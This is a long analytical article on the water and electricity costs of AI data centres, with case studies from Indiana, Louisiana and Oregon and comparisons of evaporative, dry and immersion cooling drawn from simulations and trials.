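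Lebanon doesn't yet have this water. An assessment by the State of Indiana (2026) found that the city has a strong supply for existing users and for projects with earlier allocations, but needs a new source for growth. The regional utility, Citizens Energy Group, will provide up to 25 million gallons a day by 2031, at a cost of just over $560 million. Lebanon Utilities expects up to 2 million gallons a day in 2027 and up to 10 million in 2028.

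Meta's campus should open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026). Han and colleagues warn that it may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031, but the schedule makes a long restriction less likely than their warning suggests. The 10 million gallons due in 2028 would cover Meta's whole allocation of 8 million, though Meta must share the new supply with other users, including one of the Lilly plants and 700 new homes, according to the construction magazine ENR. The campus also won't need its whole allocation until it is full of chips.

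Han and colleagues calculate that Meta's proportional share of the new water and sewage works would be about $270 million. Reports differ on how much Meta will invest in them. *Meta Breaks Ground on New $10B Data Center Campus at LEAP*, from Clinton County Daily News, gives more than $75 million, while Construction Owners gives more than $120 million. Meta has also promised to pay the full cost of its water and sewage service, so it may cover more of its share through its bills.

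Meta is separately paying for irrigation equipment that should save local farmers 200 million gallons a year. Such "replenishment" projects are common, and Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) credits them with replacing 78% of the fresh water the company consumed in 2025. They can help a river basin, but they don't let a town's mains carry any more water on a hot afternoon. Han and colleagues therefore propose that companies add as much capacity as they use, and suggest a score to measure this:

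score = (capacity added − capacity allocated) ÷ capacity available

A data centre project in Port Washington, Wisconsin, requested 1.2 million gallons of water a day from a system with less than 2 million gallons a day of spare capacity. The developer says the water is for fighting fires. The request reportedly led to upgrades costing the developer more than $100 million. The site's score would be below −0.6 without new capacity, and zero if 1.2 million gallons a day were added.

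### Northwest Louisiana

Amazon (2026) has pledged up to $400 million for public water works in northwest Louisiana. When it made the pledge in February, it planned to spend $12 billion on data centres there. In August it added a third campus and raised the total to $18 billion but left the water pledge unchanged, at up to 2.2% of the investment. Amazon plans to use water only when the outdoor temperature exceeds about 85 °F (29 °C), less than 13% of the year.

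One of the campuses will buy its water from Bossier City. It will draw several million gallons a day at its peak and pay about $12 million a year, according to Svan, a reporter for The Center Square. If "several" means five, and the campus draws water only on 13% of days, always at that peak rate, it will use about 240 million gallons a year. It would then pay about $50 per thousand gallons, nine times the average commercial price. On these assumptions, most of the money would go toward reserving capacity.

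Water systems in the area lose about a quarter of their treated water, and Amazon has agreed to fund repairs. Ken Ward, the administrator of Bossier Parish, expects the repairs to save enough water to supply the campus on ordinary days, but not in late August and September. The repairs would therefore do more to meet yearly demand than peak demand. These are still forecasts by people who support the project, since the first building won't open until 2028.

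### The Dalles, Oregon

The Dalles, a city of 16,000 people, has a much longer record. Google's data centres there used 355 million gallons of water in 2021 (Fortune, 2026), 434 million in 2024 (Columbia Gorge News) and nearly 550 million in 2025, almost 40% of the city's water (OregonLive, *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy*, 2026). These figures imply that all other customers together used no more water in 2025 than in 2024, so Google accounts for the city's recent growth in demand.

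The 2025 figure is equivalent to an average of 1.5 million gallons a day. At a peaking factor of 2.2, Google would need about 3.3 million gallons on the highest day.

In a 2021 agreement, Google promised The Dalles $28.5 million of water infrastructure, including a system that stores water underground in the rainy season for use in dry months (Ehrlich, 2026, *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*). Google says this system gives the city more than 100 million extra gallons a year. Google's own water use has grown by almost twice that amount since 2021.

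The Dalles now wants federal land in the Mount Hood forest so that it can enlarge a reservoir. The mayor, Richard Mays, told Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) that Google "is really not a factor in this at all". But OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026) points out that the city's 2024 water plan sets aside at least 1 million gallons a day for an unnamed industrial user. Google was using about that much, so the mayor's denial is hard to accept in full, even if the city had wanted a larger reservoir anyway.

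Residents learned the early figures only after a legal fight. Fortune reports that the city sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use secret and that Google paid for the lawsuit. Sierra Club's *Data Centers Are Hogging This Town's Water* quotes Mays as saying in March 2026 that the secrecy was "coming back to haunt us".

### The cost of pipes and treatment works

New water capacity costs roughly $10 to $40 for each gallon per day. Han and colleagues chose this range after comparing 17 projects, which cost from $6 to $86 depending on whether they included new sources, sewage treatment or recycling. At 5 to 25 million gallons per day, capacity for 1 GW of computing would cost $50 million to $1 billion.

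| Case | Capacity (million gallons a day) | Purchase price | Cost per year at a factor of 0.13 | Share of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest need, lowest price | 5 | $50 million | $6.5 million | 0.1% |
| Meta's share in Indiana | 8 | $270 million | $35 million | 0.4% |
| Highest need, highest price | 25 | $1 billion | $130 million | 1.5% |

Epoch's factor for buildings probably overstates the yearly cost of pipes, which last longer. Even so, water-system capacity for the one-gigawatt example can cost several times the $9 million a year that the water itself would cost at 1 litre per kWh.

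The highest price, $1 billion, is 2.6% of the campus's purchase price of $38 billion, or 2.3% of the $44 billion that Epoch gives for a gigawatt of server power. A hyperscaler can easily afford this, but a small town may not. Newton County, Georgia, where requests for water from new data centres exceed what the county can supply, expects to raise water rates by 33% over two years unless it finds outside funding. Rates there normally rise by about 2% a year.

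Han and colleagues estimate that data centres nationwide will need 697–1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030 if water use per kWh stays constant, and they value that capacity at $7–58 billion. For comparison, New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. If water use per kWh falls by 10% a year, the estimates drop to 227–604 million gallons a day and $2–24 billion.

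These totals are based on an average peaking factor of 4.5 and include the value of all the capacity, whether or not it has to be built. Some towns already have enough spare capacity, so actual construction should cost less.

### The cost of delay

Han and colleagues report that finding a new water source and bringing it into service can take 20 years. If a finished campus had to wait for water, the delay could cost far more than the water pipes.

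Leaving the one-gigawatt example idle would cost about $0.7 billion a month, which is its yearly cost of $8.5 billion minus the $0.59 billion electricity bill, divided by 12. Most of this is the cost of the chips, which lose value as newer ones appear, even if they sit unused. If the company could delay buying the chips, it would pay only for the empty buildings and land, about $0.13 billion a month. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay at a 100 MW site costs more than $500 million. Scaled up to one gigawatt, that is at least $0.4 billion a month, between the two figures above.

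Even the most expensive water works, at $1 billion, would pay for themselves if they prevented a six-week delay with the chips already installed, or an eight-month delay with the data halls still empty.

A shortage limited to hot days would be less serious. Liquid-cooled AI racks still release about a fifth of their heat into the air, and removing that heat requires the coolest supply. If a lack of water forced the campus to switch off a fifth of its computing for 13% of the year, it would lose 2.6% of its output, worth about $220 million a year at cost. That annual loss is nearly as much as Meta's one-off share of the works in Indiana.

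Companies can usually avoid both losses by installing dry coolers or air-cooled chillers and using more electricity instead. The price of that extra electricity usually sets the upper limit on what a water shortage can cost them. Waiting makes sense only where the local grid can't supply the extra power either.

### Local opposition

A project can also fail because residents oppose it. Local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 proposed US data centres, worth $41.7 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers*. More than 100 new campaigns began that quarter. Legislators in at least 11 states had introduced bills to pause construction by early 2026.

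On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against the industry in nearly every local ballot measure on data centres, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. According to the news site Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Water was one of several stated reasons. Capital B lists utility bills, water use and air pollution. The Water Foundation, which wants communities to have the power to block projects, says campaigners often mention water, but also lists electricity demand, tax breaks, noise and dislike of AI itself. Water may therefore have contributed to many of the cancellations without being the deciding factor in most of them.

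Low water use doesn't always prevent local objections. In Temple, Texas, the city council approved a water service agreement that limits a data centre to 4,000 gallons a day after an initial fill of 2 million gallons. Neighbours still raised concerns about contamination and drought, according to KXXV's *Temple City Council approves water service agreement for data center*.

Reports of conflict give a distorted picture of the industry, because data centres that cause no trouble seldom make the news. Nearly 3,000 projects are in development, compared with the 20 that were cancelled. Fortune's examples are all disputes, including a campaign against Google's permit to draw 1.5 million gallons a day in South Carolina. Loudoun County, where water supply has kept up with about 4 GW of computing, gets less attention. Conflicts can also be underreported, because companies often keep their allocations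 confidential and a utility can turn a project away before the public hears of it. TRWD's *Data Center Water Request* states that the Texas water district will deny any request that would make supply less reliable for existing customers.

### Reclaimed waste water

Some data centres cool with treated sewage instead of drinking water. Amazon uses recycled water at 24 of its data centres, according to its *Water stewardship* page. It plans to use it at more than 120 US locations by 2030, which should save 530 million gallons of drinking water a year. That is slightly less than Google used in The Dalles alone in 2025. The city of Lacy Lakeview, Texas, where a developer has proposed a large campus, plans to buy 665,000 gallons of treated waste water a day, according to The Texas Tribune.

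Cooling with reclaimed water reduces demand on a town's drinking-water system, but the cooling towers evaporate just as much water. If the town used to return its treated sewage to a river, people downstream lose the water that evaporates.

The cost of recycling water depends heavily on how clean the water has to be. In Han and colleagues' comparison, a recycling plant linked to xAI's data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, costs about $6 per gallon of daily capacity. San Diego's project, which purifies waste water until it is fit to drink, costs $46 per gallon. A plant like the one in Memphis, sized for Meta's Indiana allocation of 8 million gallons a day, would cost $48 million, or $6.2 million a year.

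If the plant ran at full capacity all year, its purchase price would add about $2 to each thousand gallons. A campus that averages 1.27 million gallons a day would leave most of that capacity idle, raising the figure to about $13, excluding running costs and pipes. At San Diego's price, it would be about $100. Reclaimed water is therefore cheapest at sites that evaporate water all year, or where other customers, such as farms and factories, can use the plant's output in the cooler months.

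## Simulations of the trade between water and electricity

Dry cooling, which doesn't evaporate water, has traditionally used more electricity than evaporative cooling. A company may choose it if it can't get enough water for a site or doesn't want to pay for the pipes. This trade between water and electricity no longer holds everywhere, because liquid-cooled AI chips can use much warmer coolant than older servers.

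### Hot afternoons and yearly averages

Operators report the largest electricity savings from evaporative cooling for the hottest hours. Amazon, quoted by the American Public Power Association, says evaporative cooling at its Louisiana campuses will reduce electricity demand by 25–35% during summer peaks. Amazon (2026) gives the same range in a brochure for Madison County, Mississippi, where it expects to need water for less than 9% of the year.

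Elsewhere Amazon writes that chillers typically need 25–35% more electricity, which would mean that evaporation needs only 20–26% less. For evaporation to need 25–35% less, chillers would have to need 33–54% more. If the percentages cover the whole site, and its PUE on a hot day is 1.1 with evaporation, chillers would raise it to 1.4–1.5 if they need 25–35% more electricity, and to 1.5–1.7 if they need 33–54% more. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 for companies other than hyperscalers, so the smaller saving of 20–26% is easier to believe.

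The saving is smaller over a whole year because chillers run only when the weather requires them, which in Louisiana is less than 13% of the year. If chillers raised the site's electricity use by 25–35% in those hours and not at all in the rest, its yearly use would rise by 3–5%.

The yearly gap can be wider in a desert. Han and colleagues compare two Google sites using the company's 2025 environmental report. The Nevada site, which relies mainly on non-evaporative cooling, had an annual PUE 6.4–10.2% higher than the other site, which relies heavily on evaporation. These are measurements from working data centres, but the two sites may differ in other ways, such as age or how full they are.

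The yearly figure determines the electricity bill, while the peak figure determines the size of the grid connection, which can matter more.

### The price at which saving water pays

Dry cooling pays for itself if the water it saves costs more than the extra electricity it uses. The two are equal at this price:

break-even water price = extra electricity per kWh of computing × electricity price ÷ water saved per kWh of computing

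Suppose that, for each kWh of computing, dry cooling uses an extra 0.08 kWh and cuts water consumption by 1 litre. The extra electricity is realistic for a hot, dry place, since the Nevada gap is 0.07–0.11 kWh if the more efficient site has a PUE of 1.09. At 8.34 cents per kWh, saving a litre of water costs 0.67 cents in electricity, or $6.67 per cubic metre.

The same cubic metre would have cost the operator about $2.62. A tower that consumes 74% of its intake takes in 1.35 cubic metres for each one it evaporates and drains the remaining 0.35. At the average US commercial prices of $5.56 per thousand gallons for water and $6.86 for waste water, the intake costs $1.98 and disposal costs $0.64. Water and sewage prices would have to rise about two and a half times before dry cooling paid for itself.

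In the one-gigawatt example, dry cooling would add $41 million a year to the electricity bill and save $16 million on water and sewage. The net cost of $25 million is 0.3% of what the campus costs a year. A hyperscaler could easily pay that to avoid a dispute over water, or to start a year earlier in a town with no spare capacity.

Evaporation at power stations offsets some of the water saved on site. *When Does Adiabatic Cooling Outperform Dry Cooling?* (Mokkapati and Das, 2026) gives an average water consumption of about 1.9 litres per kWh for US electricity generation. Berkeley Lab's figure for the electricity that data centres buy is 4.52 litres per kWh. For each litre saved on site, the table subtracts the water used to generate the extra 0.08 kWh.

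| Electricity supply | Litres consumed per kWh generated | Extra litres at power stations | Net litres saved | Electricity cost per net cubic metre saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US average (Mokkapati and Das) | 1.9 | 0.15 | 0.85 | $7.90 |
| US data centres (Berkeley Lab) | 4.52 | 0.36 | 0.64 | $10.50 |
| Hydropower-heavy Northwest (Mokkapati and Das) | 7.3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | $16 |

Dry cooling would increase total water consumption only if generating each kWh consumed more than 12.5 litres of water. No mixed grid in the table comes close to that, and the highest value depends on how much reservoir evaporation one attributes to electricity. Karimi and colleagues' case study of data centres in Phoenix, cited by Mokkapati and Das, also found that air-cooled sites used less water in total, even after counting power generation, despite having a higher PUE.

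### Fans and compressors

The break-even price depends heavily on whether evaporation saves compressor electricity or only fan electricity. Figures from the Federal Energy Management Program imply that a compressor uses up to about 0.25 kWh to move 1 kWh of heat. Evaporating 1.5 litres of water removes the same amount of heat. When a cooling tower can run without a chiller but a dry system needs one, saving 1 kWh of electricity can therefore take as little as about 6 litres of water. Fans use far less electricity than compressors, so saving only fan electricity takes much more water per kWh.

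Mokkapati and Das simulated the second case. Their 10 MW site has no chillers and uses warm liquid, which outdoor coolers must return at 41.7 °C. One design uses dry coolers, and the other uses adiabatic coolers, which add a mist spray on hot days. They modelled both in 12 US cities, nearly all in the dry West, and sized the equipment for three levels of summer heat, which gave 36 combinations. Dry coolers could provide enough cooling in 29 of them, and in those 29 the mist cut the coolers' electricity use by a median of 30.5%.

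The 30.5% saving is similar to Amazon's as a percentage, but it applies to a much smaller amount of electricity. The carbon savings that Mokkapati and Das report imply that the mist saved at most about 0.005 kWh per kWh of heat removed, compared with 0.08 kWh in the worked example above.

| What evaporation saves | Litres of water per kWh saved | Electricity cost per cubic metre of water saved |
|---|---|---|
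| A compressor using 0.25 kWh per kWh of heat | 6 | $13.90 |
| Worked example, averaged over a year | 12.5 | $6.67 |
| Fan power, best case (Boise) | 31 | $2.66 |
| Fan power, median case | 63 | $1.33 |
| Fan power, worst case (Tucson) | 213 | $0.39 |

All of the costs in the table assume an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kWh. The misting system drains no water to control mineral build-up, so only the average water price applies, which is $1.47 per cubic metre. At the median site, each cubic metre of water would save $1.33 of electricity, which is close to break-even.

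With local prices, Mokkapati and Das also found that the two designs cost nearly the same. Misting was cheaper in six cities and dry cooling in four, but in eight of the ten, a 20% change in water and electricity prices could reverse the ranking. The largest average difference was in El Paso, where dry cooling saved $25,400 a year. That is 0.03% of the $85 million annual cost of a 10 MW AI site, at $8.5 million per MW a year. The comparison excludes the cost of buying the coolers, which could easily outweigh this difference.

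Mokkapati and Das warn that charges for peak power use could favour misting. They estimate the gap in peak demand at about 3 MW, worth $360,000–720,000 a year. That estimate is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which the dry coolers in El Paso average less than 0.1 MW over the year. A gap of 3 MW would be more typical of a site with chillers.

Another weakness of the study is that Mokkapati works for Nimbus, a cooling company that owns the simulation software and keeps its spray formula secret, and that nobody outside the company has rerun the calculations. Still, the results do not strongly favour misting.

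In the hottest cities, the choice depends on climate and regulation as well as cost. Dry coolers in Phoenix and Las Vegas could not supply liquid at 41.7 °C at any of the three heat levels, because the outdoor air was about as hot as the liquid or hotter. Southern Nevada has restricted evaporative cooling in new data centres, so a site there needs either chips that accept warmer liquid or chillers.

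### Warm liquid in 57 cities

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied how warm the liquid would have to be for outdoor equipment to cool it without a chiller. They simulated 57 cities representing 19 climate zones, with liquid entering the racks at temperatures from 20 to 50 °C. For each hour of a typical year, the model calculates whether the outdoor equipment can cool the liquid enough, and switches on a chiller if it can't. The outdoor equipment is a closed-circuit cooling tower in one version of the model and a dry cooler in the other.

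Every climate zone could do without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year if the liquid entered the racks at 33 °C with cooling towers, or at 49 °C with dry coolers. These thresholds are averages for each zone, but they also held in 56 of the 57 cities. Abu Dhabi needed one degree more in both cases.

Most places don't need liquid at 49 °C to use dry coolers. At 45 °C, they could do without chillers for 99.5% of the year across 77% of the world's land, and at 40 °C across 71%. (Land area is only a rough guide, since much of it is cold and has few data centres.)

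The remaining 0.5% of the year is the hottest 44 hours. A site that meets the threshold still needs some way to get through them, such as a chiller, a water spray or a pause in some of its computing. Chillers or sprays that run for 44 hours a year use little electricity or water, but the company still has to buy them and keep enough grid capacity or water supply to run them. The thresholds are therefore more useful for estimating yearly bills than for deciding how much equipment to install.

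Zhang and colleagues also compared liquid cooling with an efficient air-cooled system, which used water-cooled chillers and switched them off in cool weather. With air entering the servers at 25 °C and liquid at 30 °C, liquid cooling used 33–56% less cooling energy with cooling towers and 25–50% less with dry coolers. So evaporation still saved somewhat more energy at 30 °C, a common setting today.

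When the chillers stay off all year, the site's PUE falls to 1.07–1.08. This assumes very efficient electrical equipment, with losses and lighting adding only 0.02, so cooling takes about 0.05–0.06 kWh per kWh of computing. In the one-gigawatt example, lowering the PUE from 1.14 to 1.075 would save about $34 million a year, although part of the saving would come from more efficient electrical equipment rather than from cooling.

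### Why dry coolers often used less electricity

The simulations covered 589 cases, combining 19 climate zones with 31 liquid temperatures. Dry cooling had the lower PUE in 75.6% of them, which contradicts the usual view that saving water always requires more electricity.

The explanation lies in the power that fans and pumps use. A fan needs much less power when it turns slowly. In theory its power falls with the cube of the airflow, so half the airflow needs an eighth of the power. Zhang and colleagues use a less steep relationship taken from equipment in service, in which half the airflow needs about a third of the power. With warm liquid or cool weather, a dry cooler's fans can turn slowly for most of the year. The tower's fans also run slowly, but it has a spray pump as well, which in the model runs at full power whenever the outdoor temperature is above 0 °C.

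The result therefore depends heavily on how the operator controls the spray pump. A closed-circuit tower with its spray switched off works like a dry cooler. If the operator used the spray only when it saved more fan or chiller electricity than the pump consumed, much of dry cooling's advantage would disappear. Zhang and colleagues call continuous spraying common but conservative and acknowledge that switching it off when possible would save both electricity and water.

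In the simulations, starting the spray at a higher outdoor temperature saved water. When the spray ran above 1 °C, the median case took in 1.21 litres per kWh of computing, including both evaporation and blowdown. Starting it at 10 °C reduced this to 0.82 litres, at 20 °C to 0.37, and at 30 °C to 0.03, a cut of 98%. These figures cover only water. With cool liquid, starting the spray late would bring the chillers on sooner, so some of the water savings would require more electricity.

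The 75.6% figure gives the same weight to liquid at 20 °C as to liquid at 50 °C, and to every climate zone regardless of how many data centres it has, so it is also not a forecast for real data centres.

The median PUE differed little, at 1.083 with towers and 1.075 with dry coolers. For the one-gigawatt example, this gap is worth about $4 million a year, or 0.05% of the yearly cost. Even if better pump control erased the gap, a data centre with warm enough liquid could still avoid evaporating water in most climates without using noticeably more electricity for cooling.

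### Warmer chips draw more power

Warmer coolant makes servers draw more power, and PUE does not show this as a loss of efficiency. Transistors leak a little current even when switched off, and the leakage grows as they heat up. Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight line to published measurements of a liquid-cooled GPU server during a training job, with coolant at 24, 39 and 47 °C. For each extra degree, the server's power rose by about 0.28% of its power at 20 °C.

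PUE counts the leakage as computing, so the ratio can improve even when the site's total electricity use goes up.

Raising the liquid from 20 to 35 °C adds 4.2% to the servers' power, or 0.042 kWh for each kWh of computing at 20 °C, but it cuts the cooling energy of a system with towers by 13–60%, depending on the climate. In a hot place where cooling takes 0.16 kWh per kWh of computing, a 60% cut saves about 0.10 kWh, more than twice the 0.042 kWh lost to leakage. In a cool place where cooling takes 0.06 kWh, a 13% cut saves less than 0.01 kWh, so the site uses more electricity overall.

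With cooling towers, total electricity use was lowest at a liquid temperature of 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco, where the weather is mild enough to keep the chillers off much of the time even without warmer liquid. In both cities, the PUE kept improving as the liquid temperature rose well above these levels.

Leakage also makes saving water more expensive. A site that replaces towers supplying liquid at 33 °C with dry coolers supplying it at 49 °C would increase its server power by about 4.3%. At 8.34 cents per kWh, the extra electricity costs about $3 per cubic metre of water saved if the towers took in 1.21 litres per kWh, or $1.40 if they took in 2.63, the highest simulated value. Average water prices are in the same range.

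These costs are probably upper limits. The simulations keep the liquid at one temperature all year, but an operator could supply cooler liquid in cool weather and let it warm only on hot afternoons. The leakage estimate also comes from a single type of server. Newer chips with better cold plates might leak less at the same liquid temperature, though nobody has shown this for the chips now going into data centres.

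### The share of heat that air still removes

Zhang and colleagues model a rack that puts its heat into liquid. In practice, about a fifth of the heat still goes into the air, and removing that heat requires colder liquid from the facility. Han and colleagues give 29 °C as a typical temperature for the facility liquid that serves air-cooled servers, compared with about 40 °C for liquid-cooled ones.

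A simulation that includes this heat comes from the engineering firm Tetra Tech. Weller and Nichols, in *Sustainable Data Centers*, modelled a 1 MW data hall at full load in humid Houston and dry El Paso for every hour of a typical year. Liquid removes 80% of the heat and air removes 20%. Electrical losses equal to 7% of the computing load add more heat. They compared four cooling systems:

| System | Water use |
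|---|---|
| Chillers with dry coolers | None |
| Outdoor air, with water evaporated into it on hot days | Low |
| Chillers with hybrid coolers, which can run wet or dry | Medium |
| Chillers with open cooling towers | High |

In the three systems with chillers, a single loop of facility liquid serves both liquid and air cooling. The chips could accept liquid at 30 °C, but the loop has to run at about 24 °C so that it can also cool the air, which carries a fifth of the heat. If dry coolers need the outdoor air to be 5 °C cooler than the liquid, they can work alone only when it is 19 °C or colder outside, and the chillers have to help above that.

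Masanet uses the El Paso results to illustrate the trade between water and electricity. Chillers with dry coolers used less water but more electricity (low WUE, high PUE), and chillers with open towers did the reverse. Water use also varied widely by hour and season.

This is consistent with the results from the 57 cities, because the two models use the same physics but assume very different liquid temperatures and water treatment. Weller and Nichols assume that towers are drained at three cycles of concentration, while Zhang and colleagues assume nine, so the Texas towers take in a third more water for the same evaporation.

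A designer can avoid the problem by giving the air-cooled equipment its own loop. Han and colleagues describe a large data centre that uses dry coolers for its AI servers and evaporative assistance only for the others. A tower that removed a fifth of the heat all year would evaporate about 0.3 litres per kWh of computing, compared with 1.5 if it removed all the heat. A chiller doing the same job without water would use up to 0.05 kWh per kWh of computing while it ran. At that rate, saving the water would cost about $14 per cubic metre, so evaporating a little water for this part of the load on hot days makes good economic sense, provided the town can supply it.

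Both simulations also assume that the equipment works as designed. In use, dust and scale collect on coils, spray nozzles clog and sensors drift. A dirty coil needs faster fans, which would affect dry coolers most on hot days, when they have the least spare capacity. A blocked nozzle makes a spray less effective without necessarily reducing its water use. The typical-year weather data also leave out the worst heatwaves. The simulations are therefore more reliable for comparing designs than for predicting the PUE of a particular site.

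### What companies are building

Chip makers are moving towards coolant temperatures at which dry cooling works well. Zhang and colleagues report that Nvidia has indicated its Vera Rubin generation can accept liquid at up to 45 °C, but they say it is unclear whether the chips' power stays constant at that temperature. Frore Systems, which makes cold plates, advertises one that works with liquid at 53 °C.

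A limit of 45 °C would make dry cooling possible for most of the year in nearly all large data-centre markets, but outdoor temperatures in the hottest ones come close to that limit. In Phoenix, the outdoor temperature exceeds 44 °C for about 35 hours in a typical year. During those hours, a dry cooler would have to cool the liquid to within 1 °C of the air temperature, which would take an enormous coil.

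Developers have already avoided evaporative cooling at Crusoe's campus in Abilene and in Microsoft's 2024 design, without waiting for chips that can be cooled with 45 °C liquid. The Abilene campus uses air-cooled chillers, but dry coolers might be enough if the liquid could be warmer.

Amazon still evaporates water on hot days but has been doing so for fewer hours. It has designed servers to tolerate warmer air, so evaporation can start at a higher outdoor temperature. Amazon compared two identical data centres on one campus, and the one running at higher temperatures used about 50% less water. In Northern Virginia, its largest region, water use fell by 42% in a year while computing grew. The company says server failures did not increase. These results are consistent with the simulated effect of starting a spray later, although Amazon cools its halls with outdoor air rather than warm liquid.

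Google says it chooses the cooling for each campus by weighing the supply of carbon-free electricity against the supply of suitable water. It describes water cooling as energy-efficient and often more sustainable than chillers. Yet Google (2026) announced an air-cooled data centre in Wilbarger County, Texas, that will use no water for its operations and will stand beside new power plants built by the energy company AES. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Google also began building an air-cooled data centre in Horndal, Sweden, in June 2026. Residents there had worried for years that the site would take water from a nearby lake. Because Sweden's climate is cool, Google could meet their objection with little extra electricity.

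## Immersion cooling: what trials and life-cycle studies show about savings

Cold plates usually leave about a fifth of a rack's heat to the air, and removing that share requires colder water than the chips need. Immersion cooling avoids the problem by submerging the whole server, so all its heat goes into liquid. Published claims of savings run as high as 95% of cooling energy. At a large, efficient AI campus, however, the electricity saved is worth less than 1% of the yearly cost, and most of that saving disappears when immersion is compared with cold plates.

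### How the tanks work

In a single-phase tank, the fluid, often a mineral oil, stays liquid. A pump usually circulates it between the servers and a heat exchanger, but *Enough Hot Air* (Haghshenas, Setz and colleagues, 2022) describes tanks without a pump. In those, the warm fluid rises because it is less dense, flows to a heat exchanger at the side of the tank, cools and sinks.

A two-phase tank uses a fluid that boils on the chips at a low temperature, about 50 °C in the trials described below. The vapour collects in a layer above the liquid, where a coil carrying facility water condenses it, so the fluid needs no pump. If the servers produce more heat and the vapour layer rises, a valve sends more water through the coil.

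Immersion tanks can save electricity because the servers need no fans and the fluid works at a high temperature, so outdoor equipment can often cool the facility water without a chiller. A fluid that boils at 49 °C can be cooled with facility water at 40–45 °C. Tanks can also reduce construction costs because they need no air aisles, raised floor or air handlers.

Immersion cooling saves water only if the outdoor equipment is dry. An immersion system connected to a cooling tower evaporates about as much water as a cold-plate system connected to one. Some cold-plate systems can also use warm facility water.

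### Trials of single-phase tanks

Haghshenas and colleagues collected PUE values from earlier studies. In 2014, Eiland and colleagues reported 1.03 to 1.17 for a single server submerged in mineral oil. The 1.17 came from a test of maximum cooling capacity, in which efficiency was not a goal. In 2017, Matsuoka and colleagues reported less than 1.04 for a tank that relied on natural convection, compared with 1.1 for air cooling. The tank also needed about a third of the space that air cooling did. Both teams presented their results at engineering conferences.

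The Chinese cloud company Alibaba has used single-phase tanks in its own data centres and, according to Haghshenas and colleagues, reported a PUE of 1.07 and a 36% cut in total power. These figures imply an old PUE of 1.67 (1.07 ÷ 0.64) if the computers drew the same power as before, or about 1.5 if removing the fans cut their power by 10%. Alibaba therefore measured its tanks against a fairly inefficient air-cooled hall. Zhang and colleagues simulate the same PUE of 1.07 for cold plates that need no chillers.

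### The Naval Research Laboratory trial

The most informative public trial of a two-phase tank took place at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, D.C., from October 2014 to August 2015. Coles and Herrlin (2016), in *Immersion Cooling of Electronics in DoD Installations*, tested half a rack of a commercial supercomputer, with 144 processors drawing about 28 kW. They first ran it with its standard cooling, cold plates for the processors and air for everything else, then submerged it in a fluid made by 3M and connected the tank to a dry cooler.

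Coles and Herrlin report that immersion cut cooling energy by 72% and whole-site energy use by 19% in a simulated 2 MW data centre. They used a model because the immersed electronics failed so often that they could not complete the planned energy measurements.

The choice of cases also favoured the tank. In the model behind the headline figures, the standard system used the existing cooling plant of an inefficient data centre, while the tank had a new cooling tower. Part of the saving may therefore come from the tower, which evaporates water. If the whole 19% saving came from cooling, cooling must have used about 26% of the site's energy beforehand, which implies a PUE of at least 1.36. A site with a PUE of 1.14 could not save 19% by cutting cooling energy, because everything other than computing uses only 12% of its electricity.

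One comparison was based on measurements. The immersed machine performed 809 million calculations per second for each watt, 5.6% fewer than the 857 million measured with standard cooling. Its processors ran about 20 °C hotter, which Coles and Herrlin think probably caused the drop. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how a server's power rises with temperature gives almost the same loss, although they studied a different type of chip.

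The figures per watt leave out the standard system's fans and pumps, which drew another 5.3 kW, or 19% of the computers' power. Counting them would give the immersed machine the better figure, at least before adding its own pump and dry cooler. But the standard system's fans and pumps were serving only half a rack, so their share may have been unusually high. The standard system also received water at 20 °C, and would have lost some of its advantage with water as warm as the tank's.

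### Microsoft's tank at Quincy

In 2021 Microsoft started using a two-phase tank at its data centre in Quincy, Washington. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Belady on Immersion*, the tank held one rack of 48 servers, which handled real work such as employees' emails. The fluid, again from 3M, boiled at 50 °C. A closed loop carried the heat from the condenser to a dry cooler outside, and Microsoft said the loop needed no water spray because its liquid was always warmer than the outdoor air.

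The 5–15% cut in power per server usually attributed to Microsoft's immersion tank at Quincy comes from an earlier Microsoft investigation, although Quincy is often cited as evidence that immersion saves energy. Christian Belady, who led the company's advanced data-centre development, told Data Center Knowledge (*Microsoft’s Tiny Data Center Liquid Cooling Experiment Is a Big Deal*) that the Quincy phase would test basic functions, such as whether immersion affected performance and how easily technicians could adapt to it.

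Together, the trials are good evidence that an immersion tank can remove all of a server's heat with very little cooling electricity, and that a dry cooler can release that heat outdoors. They are much weaker evidence of what a large AI campus would save. The Navy's half rack drew less than a quarter of the power of one Nvidia NVL72 rack, and neither it nor the Quincy tank held current AI chips. Companies also choose where to test, and they or their suppliers usually publish the results. The Navy trial is more credible because Coles and Herrlin concluded that the technology was "not viable at this time" even though 3M helped to run the trial.

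### Microsoft's life-cycle study

A trial measures electricity use only while the servers run, whereas a life-cycle assessment also counts the energy, water and emissions from extracting raw materials and from making, transporting and disposing of equipment. Microsoft researchers published such an assessment in *Nature* in 2025, comparing cold plates, single-phase immersion and two-phase immersion with air cooling.

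Microsoft reports that cold plates and two types of immersion cooling cut greenhouse gas emissions by 15–21%, energy demand by 15–20% and water consumption by 31–52% over a data centre's lifetime, compared with air cooling. Cold plates alone cut emissions and energy demand by about 15% each, and water consumption by 30–50%. Immersion therefore improved on cold plates by at most about six percentage points in emissions and five in energy. Teresa Nick, one of the researchers, found it interesting that cold plates "could be as good as the two immersion cooling methods".

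The water figures include the water used to generate electricity and make components, so they do not measure how much water a data centre would save on site. Microsoft points out that they also depend on the assumed design. Switching from an ordinary electricity grid to fully renewable power cut emissions by 85–90% regardless of cooling method, at least four times the reduction from the best cooling system.

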